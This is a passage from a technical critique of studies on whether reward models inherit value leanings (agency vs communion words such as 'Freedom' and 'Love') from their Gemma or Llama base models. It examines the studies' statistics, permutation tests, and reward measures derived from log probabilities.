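Here q is the question and r is the reward score. Elle then compares these shares with the answers of a demographic group, such as people over 65 or people who earn less than $30,000. For options with a natural order, the comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of the share would have to move to make the two distributions match, and how far along the scale. With N options, the largest possible distance is N − 1. The alignment score for a question is

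alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

and its average over all questions runs from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match).

In an invented example, a reward model gives the four options of the robot question scores of 1, 2, 0.5 and 0. Softmax turns these into shares of 21%, 58%, 13% and 8%. If 20%, 40%, 30% and 10% of a group chose those options, the distance is 0.23 and the alignment is 0.92.

This method has a serious weakness because the scale of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. Doubling the four scores leaves the order of the options unchanged, but the share of the second option rises to 83% and the alignment falls to 0.83. A model that gave all four options the same score would have an alignment of 0.90. High alignment can therefore come from small differences between scores rather than from agreement with people.

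Elle found that alignment depends more on the reward model than on the demographic group. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models and the participants' feedback, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver reward model to 0.930 for OpenAssistant's larger Pythia model. Elle suggests that more capable models might be better aligned, but differences in the unit of the scores could produce the same pattern.

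The study focuses more on relative alignment, meaning which groups a model matches better than others. On the Pew questions, the seven models ranked the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Agreement was high for groups defined by income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.80), but low for ethnicity (0.30) and close to zero for US citizenship (0.05). The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Agreement was weaker on PRISM, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.66 depending on the attribute.

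A Friedman test, which checks whether some groups consistently rank higher than others, gave a highly significant result for the Pew questions. The paper reports almost the same test statistic (295.7) for PRISM, which has different questions and respondents, so one figure is probably a mistake.

Elle argues that relative alignment matters most because two reward models with the same preference rankings would produce the same language model after training. This is too strong, since reinforcement learning also responds to the size of score differences. Ranking the groups also doesn't remove the problem with the unit, because the ranks are based on the same softmax shares. If a reward model's scores lie close together, its shares will be nearly equal, and it will match divided groups better than groups whose members mostly agree. Several models with nearly equal shares could therefore produce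 similar group rankings without sharing any opinions. This might explain why groups with more extreme political views tended to rank low. Comparing each group with a uniform distribution would show how much of the pattern comes from this effect.

Surveys of reward models avoid some problems that arise with chatbots. Elle points out that chatbots may refuse to answer, give an invalid answer or respond differently when the format of the question changes. Researchers also disagree about whether language models express stable preferences, and Christian and colleagues cite *Randomness, Not Representation* by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) in this debate. A reward model scores every option, so it can't refuse, but the format could still affect its scores. Elle tested this by varying the layout, the wording and the order of the options, and found no significant effect on the ranking of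 the answers. But the test covered only one survey question, so it is weak evidence about the other 492.

Unlike the dictionary method, the survey method deals with specific issues and lets researchers compare the results with real human answers. But Elle's results can't show what a reward model takes from its base model, because the analysis doesn't group the seven models by base model, and the models also differ in developer and preference data. Putting the same questions to reward models that differ only in their base model would be more informative, especially if researchers compared how the models rank the options instead of comparing the softmax shares.

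## Testing whether reward models differ by base model

Any two groups of reward models will differ somewhat in their value profiles, even if the models are assigned to groups at random. To show that the base model matters, researchers need evidence that Gemma-based and Llama-based models differ by more than randomly chosen groups would. Christian and colleagues looked for this evidence in two papers, using the same ten models. Their 2025 paper compares complete token rankings, one pair of models at a time, and their 2026 paper compares how the two families rank value words.

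### Comparing token rankings pair by pair

For the 2025 analysis, Christian and colleagues compared how ten models ranked the shared tokens as answers to the "greatest thing" question, calculating Kendall's tau for each of the 45 pairs of models. All the values were positive, but some pairs agreed far more closely than others. The researchers also mapped the models so that those with similar rankings were close together. Models tended to be near others with the same base model, the same developer or a similar number of parameters.

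These properties overlap, so the map can't show which of them matters. To separate them, the researchers used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares a table of observed similarities with the tables that different explanations predict. They built four such tables, which give these values for any two models:

- base = 1 if the two models share a base model, otherwise 0
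- developer = 1 if they share a developer, otherwise 0
- size = 1 / (1 + difference in billions of parameters)
- rank = 1 / (1 + difference in rank on the RewardBench leaderboard)

For example, Skywork's first Gemma-based model ranked fifth in January 2025 and its Llama-based model ranked tenth. They have 27 and 8 billion parameters, so the pair gets 0 for base, 1 for developer, 0.05 for size and about 0.17 for rank. A linear regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the observed values:

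tau = a + b₁·base + b₂·developer + b₃·size + b₄·rank

In the 2026 paper by Christian and colleagues, base model, developer, size and leaderboard rank are each significant predictors of tau when used alone in the regression (p < .001). The base model alone explains 27% of the variance in tau (R² = .27). With all four in the regression, leaderboard rank is the only clear predictor (p < .0001). The p-value for the base model is between the usual threshold of .05 and .10, and those for developer and size are above .10. The researchers then used a stepwise procedure, which adds and removes predictors to find the best combination. It kept the base model (coefficient 0.05) and leaderboard rank (coefficient 0.69), which together explain 80% of the variance (R² = .80).

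The figure of .27 includes variance that could be due to anything correlated with the base model, including size, while the joint regression attributes to the base model only what the other predictors can't explain. The 2026 paper's statement that over a quarter of the variance "could be attributed to" the base model is therefore too strong. The 2025 paper's conclusion that the base model drives differences beyond those related to leaderboard rank is also too strong, since it depends on a p-value that misses the usual threshold and on a stepwise procedure. Stepwise procedures tend to make the surviving predictors look better than they are, because the same data are used to select and test them.

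Comparing 0.05 with 0.69 also exaggerates the importance of rank. Two different models can't share a rank, so the rank predictor is at most 0.5. If the coefficients are in the original units, neighbours on the leaderboard have a predicted tau about 0.28 higher than models ten places apart, while sharing a base model adds 0.05.

Leaderboard rank is an odd control variable. A good base model can help a reward model reach a high rank, in which case controlling for rank removes part of the effect researchers want to measure. A model's rank also depends on what else is on the leaderboard. Between January and September 2025, the gap between Ray2333's Gemma-based model and its smaller Llama-based model grew from 12 places to 17, although neither model had changed.

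A more serious problem may be that the regression included the diagonal of the table of tau values. The diagonal of this 10 × 10 table compares each model with itself, so tau and all four predictors are exactly 1 there. The researchers say they used the "flattened" table but don't say whether they removed the diagonal. Keeping it would make the predictors appear to explain tau even if none of them mattered. If tau were the same for every pair of different models, a regression on base model alone over all 100 entries would still have an R² of .10 and a p-value of about .001. A regression on leaderboard rank alone would have an R² of .80, because that predictor is 1 on the diagonal and at most 0.5 everywhere else.

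The published figures suggest that the researchers kept the diagonal, where each model is compared with itself. The two coefficients, the R² of .80, and the published ranks and base models determine the R² for the base model alone. It is about .28 with the diagonal and .37 without it, and the cited figure is .27. (This assumes the coefficients are in the original units, because standardised ones couldn't produce an R² of .80 in either case.) If this reconstruction is right, much of the apparent dominance of leaderboard rank comes from comparing models with themselves. The base model still has an effect, since the same arithmetic implies that tau is at least 0.1 higher on average when two models share a base model. But it could explain more or less than 27% of the variance among the 45 pairs of different models.

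The 45 pairs of models aren't independent. Each model belongs to nine pairs, so one unusual model affects nine values. An ordinary regression treats the pairs as independent, which makes its p-values too low. The usual remedy is the Mantel test, which shuffles the labels among the ten models, recalculates the predictors and counts how often a shuffled version fits as well as the real one.

### Comparing how the families rank value words

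The pairwise analysis can show that rankings differ between families, but it contains no information about values. For this, the 2026 paper by Christian and colleagues uses the median ranks described in the previous section, with one median for each combination of reward model, question and value category. The researchers analysed them with a mixed-effects model, a regression that separates the effects of interest from variation between the units in the sample. In simplified form:

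median rank = effects of family, category and framing + their interactions + u + error

Here u is a separate adjustment for each reward model, included because medians from the same reward model may be similar. The statistical model also includes effects for question wording.

The result of most interest is the three-way interaction between family, category and framing. It measures whether the difference between the families changes when the question asks for the worst thing instead of the best. In this invented example, the numbers show how many places higher a family ranks communion than agency:

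| Family | "Best thing" | "Worst thing" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-based | 30 | −10 | 40 |
| Llama-based | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Difference | 25 | −20 | 45 |

The three-way interaction is the 45 in the corner. It would be zero if Gemma-based models put communion 25 places further ahead than Llama-based models under both framings. In the previous section's terms, it is twice the difference between the families in v, the part of the lead that comes from values.

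In the real data, the three-way interaction for agency and communion is significant (p below .001), and so are all the follow-up comparisons between the families (p below .01). Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, is 0.40 to 0.43 for these differences. If the medians follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means a randomly chosen median from the family with the higher average exceeds one from the other family about 61% of the time, versus 50% if there were no difference. Christian and colleagues call this a medium effect. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

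A modest average difference can still matter at the top of the ranking, since reinforcement learning pushes a language model towards the highest-scoring answers. The researchers therefore counted the value words among each model's ten highest-ranked tokens, using the tokens that both vocabularies contain. They give these averages per model:

| | Gemma-based | Llama-based |
|---|---|---|
| Communion tokens in the top ten | 5 | 3.67 |
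| Agency tokens in the top ten | 0 | 2.33 |
| Average place of the communion tokens | 2.88 | 3.75 |
| Average place of the agency tokens | none in the top ten | 6.67 |

Llama-based models give agency more weight than Gemma-based models do, and no Gemma-based model has an agency token in its top ten. This difference does not mean that Llama-based models prefer agency to communion, since they also have more communion tokens than agency tokens and rank the communion tokens higher.

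Token counts can also overstate the number of different words, because one high-scoring word can fill several places in a top ten with its different spellings.

The results for the moral foundations are more mixed. The table shows which family ranks each group of words higher.

| Words for | Higher as the "best thing" | Higher as the "worst thing" | Reverses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama-based | Gemma-based | yes |
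| Communion | Gemma-based | Llama-based | yes |
| Care | Gemma-based | Llama-based | yes |
| Fairness | Llama-based | no significant difference | unclear |
| Authority | Llama-based | Llama-based | no |
| Loyalty | Gemma-based | Gemma-based | no |
| Sanctity | Gemma-based | Gemma-based | no |

All five moral foundations show a difference for the "best thing" (p < .001), but only the difference for care clearly reverses, as the previous section explained. Care is close in meaning to communion, so the care result may largely repeat the communion result with a different dictionary.

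### What the permutation tests count as an observation

The follow-up comparisons are permutation tests. To test whether two groups differ, a researcher calculates the difference between their averages, then repeatedly shuffles the group labels and recalculates it. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the original one. The data don't have to follow a bell curve, but the researcher must choose what to shuffle.

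Whole reward models are the natural choice here, because the question is whether those built on Gemma differ from those built on Llama. But there are only 210 ways to divide ten models into groups of four and six. One of them is the real division, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/210, or about .005, even if every Gemma-based model ranks communion higher than every Llama-based model.

The 2026 paper by Christian and colleagues reports several p-values below .001, which is impossible if the tests shuffled whole models. The paper's correction for multiple tests makes the discrepancy larger. A researcher who runs 40 independent tests at the .05 level has an 87% chance of at least one false positive when no real difference exists. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Christian and colleagues give a corrected threshold of .00125, which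 is .05 divided by 40, but they don't list 40 tests, and the table above contains only 14 comparisons. The lowest corrected p-value that a whole-model test could produce is 40/210, or .19, with 40 tests and 14/210, or .067, with 14 tests, so no result could be significant in either case.

(It is also unclear how the paper applies the threshold. It treats results with "p < .01" as significant, though .01 is well above .00125. The figure captions describe the tests as Bonferroni-corrected, so the reported p-values may already include the correction.)

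The paper doesn't specify what the tests shuffled, but the results suggest they shuffled individual medians. Each category and framing has 270 medians, 27 for each of the ten models. With 270 observations, a d between 0.40 and 0.43 corresponds to a p-value between about .0014 and .0006 in an ordinary t-test. Multiplied by four to correct for the four comparisons of agency and communion, the p-value is still below .01, as the paper reports. With only ten observations, one per model, the same d would give a p-value above .5.

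Other parts of the paper fit this interpretation. When Christian and colleagues compare the probabilities of one Gemma and one Llama language model, their test has 208 degrees of freedom. One gets that number by counting each of the 216 medians (two models, two categories and 54 questions) as a separate observation. They also say their reanalysis of the 2025 token search, which has the same ten reward models but only two questions, has too little statistical power for a significance test. If the number of models determined the power, 52 more wordings wouldn't have helped much.

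The 27 questions are all rewordings of the same question, so their medians are not independent observations of a model. "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?" and "What, in a single word, is the best thing ever?" will produce almost the same ranking. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues found that scores for "best" and "greatest" were highly correlated in all ten models. If a reward model happens to rank "family" high for one wording, it will probably do so for the other 26, and a test that counts every median as an observation will treat this as 27 pieces of evidence.

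The size of the problem depends on how much of the variation within a family comes from stable differences between its models rather than differences between wordings. If this share is ρ, 270 medians contain about as much information as 270 / (1 + 26ρ) independent ones. The table shows how this affects a d of 0.40. The p-value in every row except the first comes from a t-test with ten models as the sample.

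| ρ | Equivalent number of independent medians | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 270 | .001 |
| 0.1 | 75 | .13 |
| 0.3 | 31 | .31 |
| 0.5 | 19 | .41 |
| 0.9 | 11 | .53 |

Even a small ρ would make the result non-significant. The paper doesn't report ρ, but it is unlikely to be close to zero for questions this similar.

The mixed-effects model is supposed to handle this problem by grouping the medians by reward model, but it does so only if it allows for the right differences between reward models. The simplest version, shown in the formula above, lets each reward model's medians shift up or down together. Ranks leave little room for such a shift, because moving agency words up the ranking tends to move communion words down. The gap between agency and communion can easily vary between reward models, and so can the effect of the framing on that gap. A mixed-effects model that leaves out this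 variation will treat each wording as new evidence about the family. Christian and colleagues say only that they grouped the data by reward model, so the p-value for the three-way interaction may be too low for the same reason as the others.

This doesn't mean the differences are accidental. The p-values may be reasonable evidence for the narrower claim that these ten models differ on average by family, however the question is worded. They are much weaker evidence that the next Gemma-based reward model will rank communion higher than the next Llama-based one, which is what someone choosing a base model would want to know.

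The researchers could test the broader claim with the data they have. They could calculate one number for each reward model, such as v, and then shuffle whole models between the Gemma and Llama groups. This would replace four tests with one. If all four Gemma-based models had a higher v than all six Llama-based models, the p-value would be .005, which would be fairly strong evidence for a sample of ten.

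### What else separates the two families

A valid p-value would show that the families differ, but the base model might not be the reason. The size difference described in the first section could also explain the result. Statistical adjustment can't do much about this, because the Gemma-based models all have 27 billion parameters except Ray2333's, which has 2 billion. Estimating how a Gemma-based reward model with 8 billion parameters would behave requires an assumption about how size affects values, and the ten models provide almost no data to check it.

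Developer is easier to control for, because Skywork, nicolinho and Ray2333 each built reward models on both families. A permutation test can shuffle base-model labels only within each developer. Skywork has two Gemma-based models and one Llama-based model, which allows three arrangements. Nicolinho has one of each, which allows two, and Ray2333 has one Gemma-based and two Llama-based models, which allows three. LxzGordon and RLHFlow have no Gemma-based models in the sample, so their models don't affect the test. This gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 arrangements, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/18, or .056. The ten models therefore can't produce a result below .05 once the test controls for developer, however large the difference is.

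Some of the ten models are also closely related. The newer of Skywork's two Gemma-based models is a revision of the older one, so counting both among the four Gemma-based models gives Skywork's choices a lot of influence on the Gemma average. Dropping one would leave only 84 ways to divide the remaining nine models and raise the lowest possible p-value from .005 to .012.

Models from different developers may also share preference data. Christian and colleagues mention that the Gemma-based and Llama-based Ray2333 models they plot alongside their own were trained partly on Skywork's preference data. If anything, sharing data across families should make them more alike, so a difference that persists is easier to attribute to the base model. But it also makes the ten models less independent, because an oddity in Skywork's data could affect several developers' results at once.

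Developers can also build a reward model by further training an existing reward model instead of a language model. The paper's list of the ten models wouldn't show this, because it gives only the original family, such as Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1. If two Llama-based models in the sample were trained from the same reward model, they would share its preference training as well as its base model. Some of their similarity would then come from that preference training but appear to come from Llama. Anyone repeating the analysis should trace each model's starting weights and treat models trained from the same reward model as a single group.

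These confounds affect the ten public models but not the experiments in which Christian and colleagues train reward models themselves.

### What a stronger test would need

More reward models per family would help most. A test that shuffles whole models needs at least seven in each family before a two-sided p-value can fall below .00125, but a good chance of detecting a difference may require many more. If the average difference between the families is 0.4 standard deviations, a study would need about 100 reward models in each family for an 80% chance of finding it at the usual .05 level. There may not be that many independent reward models built on Gemma and Llama.

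A cheaper alternative is matched pairs, in which one developer trains a reward model on each base model with the same data. If the base model has no effect, each pair's difference is equally likely to favour either family. If six pairs all favoured the same family, the two-sided p-value would be 2/64, or .03. The present sample has only three developers with models in both families, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8, or .25. The two models in each pair should also match in size, which rules out most existing pairs.

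Another improvement would be to take the choice of words into account. The dictionary's agency and communion words are only a sample of the words that could represent these values. The analysis by Christian and colleagues reduces each category to its median rank before any testing starts, so the p-values include no uncertainty about the words. The researchers could instead analyse the rank of every word and treat words as random effects, much as they treat reward models:

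rank = effects of family, category and framing + their interactions + u(model) + w(word) + q(question) + error

The statistical model should also allow the difference between the families to vary from word to word, and the gap between agency and communion to vary from one reward model to another. This would show whether the families differ on agency words in general or only on a few of them. A simpler check is to draw new word lists at random from the dictionary, with repeats, and see how much the result changes. If removing "freedom" and "love" made most of the difference disappear, the finding would reflect the popularity of those two words more than a general difference in agency and communion.

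Treating questions as random effects has a limit here, because the 27 positive questions sample only different wordings of one question. No statistical model can use them to predict how the families would rank value words in answer to a question about careers or marriage. That requires questions on different subjects, and ten of those would be more useful than another hundred versions of "the greatest thing ever".

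Researchers should also report the uncertainty of the effect size. If they treat the 270 medians as independent, the 95% confidence interval for a d of 0.40 is about 0.15 to 0.65. If they treat the ten models as the observations, and the models' averages also differ by 0.40 standard deviations, the interval is about −0.9 to 1.7. That range includes a very large difference in the reported direction, no difference, and a considerable difference in the opposite direction.

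## Reading values from the base model's probabilities

If reward models inherit their leanings, the language models they start from should already differ in the same direction. Christian and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They ranked agency and communion words by the probability each model gives them. They also treated the difference between the two models' probabilities as a reward.

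### Ranking value words by log probability

The first method repeats the dictionary analysis used on reward models, but with log probabilities in place of reward scores. The researchers put the same questions to a language model, record the log probability of each value word as the first token of the reply, and take median ranks as before. This takes much less compute than scoring words with a reward model, because a single run gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary. The word list is the 82 lower-case nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies.

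On the positive questions, the instruction-tuned Llama ranks agency words higher than the instruction-tuned Gemma does, and Gemma ranks communion words higher than Llama does. On the negative questions, both differences reverse. The pretrained versions of the two models show the same pattern.

Christian and colleagues tested the reversal with an analysis of variance, which compares the variation an effect explains with the variation left unexplained. The three-way interaction between model, category and framing gave F(1,208) = 58.3 for the instruction-tuned models and F(1,208) = 43.2 for the pretrained ones, both with p below .001. The 208 degrees of freedom are the 216 medians (27 for each of the eight combinations of model, category and framing) minus one estimated mean per combination. These figures mean that the interaction explains about 22% of the variance not explained by the other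 effects in the instruction-tuned models, and about 17% in the pretrained ones.

The 27 questions are rewordings of one another, so these p-values are too low, for the reason given in the previous section. The test also includes just one model per family at each stage, so it shows only that the pattern is consistent across wordings in these particular models.

The result for the pretrained models matters most for working out where the difference comes from. If they already differ, Google's and Meta's instruction tuning can't have created all of it. But a pretrained model won't necessarily answer a question in one word, and may continue with another question. Restricting the ranking to 82 nouns hides this problem but doesn't solve it, because all the nouns could be improbable continuations whose order means little.

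Using lower-case words raises a similar concern for the instruction-tuned models, which normally start a reply with a capital letter. In a later comparison of Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 9B, "Love" is one of the two tokens that differ most, while "love" scores almost zero. This suggests that both models rarely start a reply with "love". The ranking of the 82 nouns may therefore describe words that neither model would use in that form.

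### Why a probable word isn't always a valued one

A language model's probabilities depend on everything that makes a text likely, including its grammar. Christian and colleagues used only nouns here partly because language models are more sensitive than reward models to whether an answer is grammatical. The verb "succeed" is a grammatically poor answer to a question about the greatest thing, so a low probability for it is weak evidence of how much the model values agency.

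Word frequency also affects a model's probabilities. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) tested how often BERT, an early language model from Google, chose the wrong form of a verb. In sentences made of nonsense word combinations, the error rate was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common in the training text as the wrong one, and 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common, even though the grammar was equally clear in both cases.

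A third problem is that different ways of saying the same thing compete for probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of "computer" and "PC". If a model divides its probability between the two, a worse answer with only one common name can get a higher probability than either. In the same way, "freedom" loses probability to "liberty", and "love" loses it to "Love" and "LOVE". Reward models don't have this problem because they score each answer separately.

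*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that such competition is harmless when the total probability of all strings outside the list of answers is smaller than the gap between the top two answers on the list, because no redistribution of that probability can then change which answer wins. A list of lower-case nouns is unlikely to meet this condition, since most of the probability probably goes to other tokens.

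Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each answer's probability by how likely it already was in that kind of task. The negative questions in the Llama–Gemma comparison provide a similar correction. A word's general frequency and spelling should affect its probability about equally under both framings, so they should mostly drop out of the three-way interaction.

### A reward from one model's logits

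Despite these problems, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical argument for reading log probabilities as rewards in *Generalist Reward Models*. They start from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the behaviour of someone assumed to be pursuing it. Here the behaviour is the text that people wrote, and each next token is a choice.

A model's logits are its raw scores for the possible next tokens, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Li and colleagues show that training on next-token prediction solves the same optimisation problem as a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which the logit of a token plays the part of Q, the total reward that a writer can expect after choosing it. The reward for the token itself is then its Q minus the value V of the text that results:

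r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) = α·log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Here s is the text so far, a is the chosen token, s′ is the text with that token added, π is the model's probability, and α is a constant that sets how much randomness the theory allows. Adding up the rewards over a whole answer y to a prompt x cancels every V in the middle and leaves

r(x, y) = α·log π(y | x) + V(x)

Since V(x) is the same for every answer to the prompt, ranking answers by this "endogenous" reward gives the same order as ranking them by log probability. Christian and colleagues' first method therefore amounts to ranking words by endogenous reward, apart from the probability that the reply ends after one token.

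The argument assumes that the writers of the training text chose words close to optimally for some reward. Li and colleagues accept that, as a result, an answer that appears often in the training text gets a higher reward. The main difficulty in measuring values this way is telling whether a word is preferred or just common, and the argument assumes that common words are preferred, so it treats "the" as a rewarding word because people write it constantly.

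The rewards for individual tokens are also ambiguous. *From r to Q* (2024) proves that each reward function corresponds to exactly one optimal Q function, but adding the same number to all of a model's logits at one point in the text changes its Q without changing any probability. The probabilities therefore don't determine the token rewards, although they do determine the reward difference between two complete answers to the same prompt.

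The method judges answer quality surprisingly well. Li and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on RM-Bench, where a reward model must pick the better of two answers. It averaged 70.2%, compared with 70.1% for the best of four trained reward models and between 44.2% and 64.6% for three other training-free methods that use the same language model. But picking the better answer is a different task from measuring values, and the researchers warn that reinforcement learning with an endogenous reward could amplify the model's existing biases.

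*LC-ERD* (2026) uses the same identity between logits and Q to recover rewards for reasoning. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes the endogenous reward, which comes from one model, from the implicit reward, which requires a second model as a reference.

### A reward from two models' probabilities

The first section gave a formula for the model that ideal training would produce from a starting model and a reward. Solving that formula for the reward gives the implicit reward in terms of the starting and final models.

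Let π₁ be the starting model. For a prompt x, training looks for the model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) over answers y from π − (1/β)·KL(π ‖ π₁)

where β is a positive constant and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) over answers from π. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise, so it penalises moving away from the starting model.

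Now define a candidate for the final model:

π₂(y | x) = π₁(y | x)·e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective and multiplying by β turns it into

log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π₂)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which means π = π₂. So π₂ is the best possible model. Taking logarithms of its formula and rearranging gives the reward:

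r(x, y) = (1/β)·log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + (1/β)·log Z(x)

Christian and colleagues use the same objective and the same formula for π₂, but their formula for the implicit reward multiplies the log ratio by β instead of 1/β. They appear to have mixed two conventions. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) multiplies the penalty by β, so the exponent becomes r/β and the log ratio is correctly multiplied by β. With β at 10, the error would make differences in reward a hundred times too large. It doesn't affect any ranking, because β is positive and the same for every answer. The formula's last term doesn't affect rankings either, because it depends only on the prompt.

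*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) made this relationship popular by using it to train language models on preference pairs without a separate reward model. There, π₁ is the model before training and π₂ the same model afterwards, so the implicit reward describes something that training really did. (Researchers also use such rewards to measure gender bias, a topic for the next section.)

Christian and colleagues instead apply the formula to two unrelated models, with Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂. This is valid for any two models that give a non-zero probability to the same answers. The result is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, although nobody trained Llama that way, so it reflects every difference between the two models, including formatting and skill as well as values. The researchers can compute it only for the 85,517 tokens in both models' vocabularies.

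### Tokens that neither model would produce

The raw log ratio has a practical flaw, because it ignores how probable a token is in the first place. The table shows invented probabilities for four tokens. The last column is the mixture-weighted log ratio (MWLR), the measure that the researchers chose. It multiplies the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

MWLR = ½(p₁ + p₂)·(log p₂ − log p₁)

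where p₁ is the first model's probability for the token and p₂ is the second's.

| Token | Gemma (p₁) | Llama (p₂) | Log ratio | MWLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 5% | 30% | 1.79 | 0.314 |
| Justice | 0.01% | 1% | 4.61 | 0.023 |
| Love | 60% | 20% | −1.10 | −0.439 |
| a fragment of code | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 million | 11.51 | 0.0000006 |

The raw log ratio ranks the code fragment as the token that most distinguishes Llama from Gemma, although even Llama would produce it only once in 10 million replies. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of such rare tokens, so they would fill both ends of the ranking. MWLR instead puts "Freedom" and "Love" at the two ends, and these words account for most of the visible difference between the models.

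A drawback of the weighting is that MWLR mixes how much two models differ on a word with how often they say it. Llama is 100 times as likely as Gemma to say "Justice" and only six times as likely to say "Freedom", yet "Freedom" gets the higher score. MWLR is also no longer an implicit reward in the strict sense, because reinforcement learning with MWLR as the reward would not turn Gemma into Llama.

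Christian and colleagues compared eight measures. The table lists them with their values for "Freedom" and the code fragment from the example above.

| Measure | Formula | Freedom | Code fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log likelihood ratio (LLR) | log p₂ − log p₁ | 1.79 | 11.51 |
| Log ratio capped at −20 (LR-20) | max(log p₂, −20) − max(log p₁, −20) | 1.79 | 3.88 |
| Log ratio capped at −10 (LR-10) | max(log p₂, −10) − max(log p₁, −10) | 1.79 | 0 |
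| p₁-weighted (p1LR) | p₁·(log p₂ − log p₁) | 0.09 | almost 0 |
| p₂-weighted (p2LR) | p₂·(log p₂ − log p₁) | 0.54 | almost 0 |
| Mixture-weighted (MWLR) | ½(p₁ + p₂)·(log p₂ − log p₁) | 0.31 | almost 0 |
| Geometric mean-weighted (GMLR) | √(p₁·p₂)·(log p₂ − log p₁) | 0.22 | almost 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon (JSLR) | ½(p₂·log(p₂/m) − p₁·log(p₁/m)), with m = ½(p₁ + p₂) | 0.11 | almost 0 |

A cap at −20 is too low to help here because it still leaves the fragment above "Freedom". Six of the measures are antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the two models only reverses the order of the tokens. The exceptions, p1LR and p2LR, can give quite different lists depending on which model comes first.

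### Planting a value and recovering it

To choose between the measures, Christian and colleagues created a known difference and checked which measures detected it. They took ten words from the authority list of the Moral Foundations Dictionary 2: respect, authority, tradition, honor, obedience, permission, hierarchy, leadership, duty and compliance. They paired each word with 36 positively framed questions and fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on the resulting 360 examples for 50 epochs. Afterwards, the model answered nine held-out questions with one of the ten words every time.

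The researchers then computed all eight measures between the original Gemma and the authority-loving version. A perfect measure would rank the ten words at the top. LR-10, p2LR, MWLR and JSLR did so when the test used the same chat template as the training (the template is the fixed text that marks where a user's message and the reply begin). Without the matching template, p2LR and MWLR tied for best. The researchers chose MWLR because it is antisymmetric. They write in the main text that MWLR outperformed every other measure, but p2LR did equally well in both tests.

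MWLR was also specific, giving a nonzero score to only one of the dictionary's ten groups of virtue and vice words, the virtue words for authority.

The test favours p2LR because the test counts only words that became more common. If training raises "obedience" from one in a million to 10%, p2LR is 1.15 and MWLR is 0.58, so both measures detect the change. If the same training lowers "Love" from 60% to one in a million, MWLR is −3.99 but p2LR is only −0.00001. A test that also counted words that became less common would have distinguished the two measures and been a better argument for MWLR than antisymmetry.

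The test was also easy, because the two models shared a vocabulary and almost all their training, and the planted change was extreme. By contrast, Gemma and Llama differ in thousands of ways, most of them unrelated to values. It would be useful to also fine-tune Gemma only on a change of style, such as putting every answer in bold, and check that no value words appear at the ends of the ranking. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) uses a stricter design for a related problem. It trains a language model with a known reward for avoiding toxic text, recovers a reward from the resulting model by inverse reinforcement learning, and compares the two rewards. Planting a reward this way would be closer to what the implicit reward is meant to describe than teaching a model ten words directly.

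### "Freedom" and "Love" in 21 pairs of models

In the comparison between the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" has the highest MWLR of all shared tokens for the "greatest thing" question. The pair of asterisks that starts bold type has the lowest, and "Love" has the second lowest. The table shows selected scores from this comparison and from those with the larger Gemma models. A positive score means that Llama gives the token a higher probability than Gemma does.

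| Token | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.504 | 0.830 | 1.294 |
| That | 0.295 | 0.205 | 0.322 |
| Un | 0.143 | 0.176 | 0.283 |
| Friend | 0.061 | 0.062 | 0.047 |
| Beauty | 0.032 | 0.054 | 0.105 |
| start of bold type | −0.506 | −0.007 | −0.001 |
| Love | −0.386 | −0.620 | −0.644 |

Christian and colleagues find it striking that an agency word and a communion word come out at the extremes of a search that doesn't use a value dictionary. They suggest that this may be among the largest differences between the two models. That seems right for the two words themselves, but it is less clear for the values. Llama's side includes "Friend" (probably the start of "Friendship") and "Har" (which may be the start of "Harmony"). "Un" is third on Llama's side in all three comparisons, and it could begin "Unity" or "Unconditional love" as easily as "Unlimited". "That"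 probably begins a sentence about how subjective the question is.

Multiplying each token's probability by the probability that the reply ends there would remove most of these fragments. It would also help with bold answers if the researchers scored the word together with its asterisks, because the first token doesn't show which word follows.

The researchers then compared each of the three sizes of Gemma 2 with seven Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, for 21 pairs in total. They averaged each word's scores across its variants in capitalization and spacing. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs. "Love" was one of the two lowest-scoring words in every pair, and "Freedom" was among the highest in 17.

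This is good evidence that the contrast isn't specific to the two small models. It is weaker evidence than 21 independent comparisons would be, because the pairs involve only ten models and each Gemma model appears in seven pairs. The comparison also uses one question and two words that had already stood out in earlier work.

### Why the gap grows with model size

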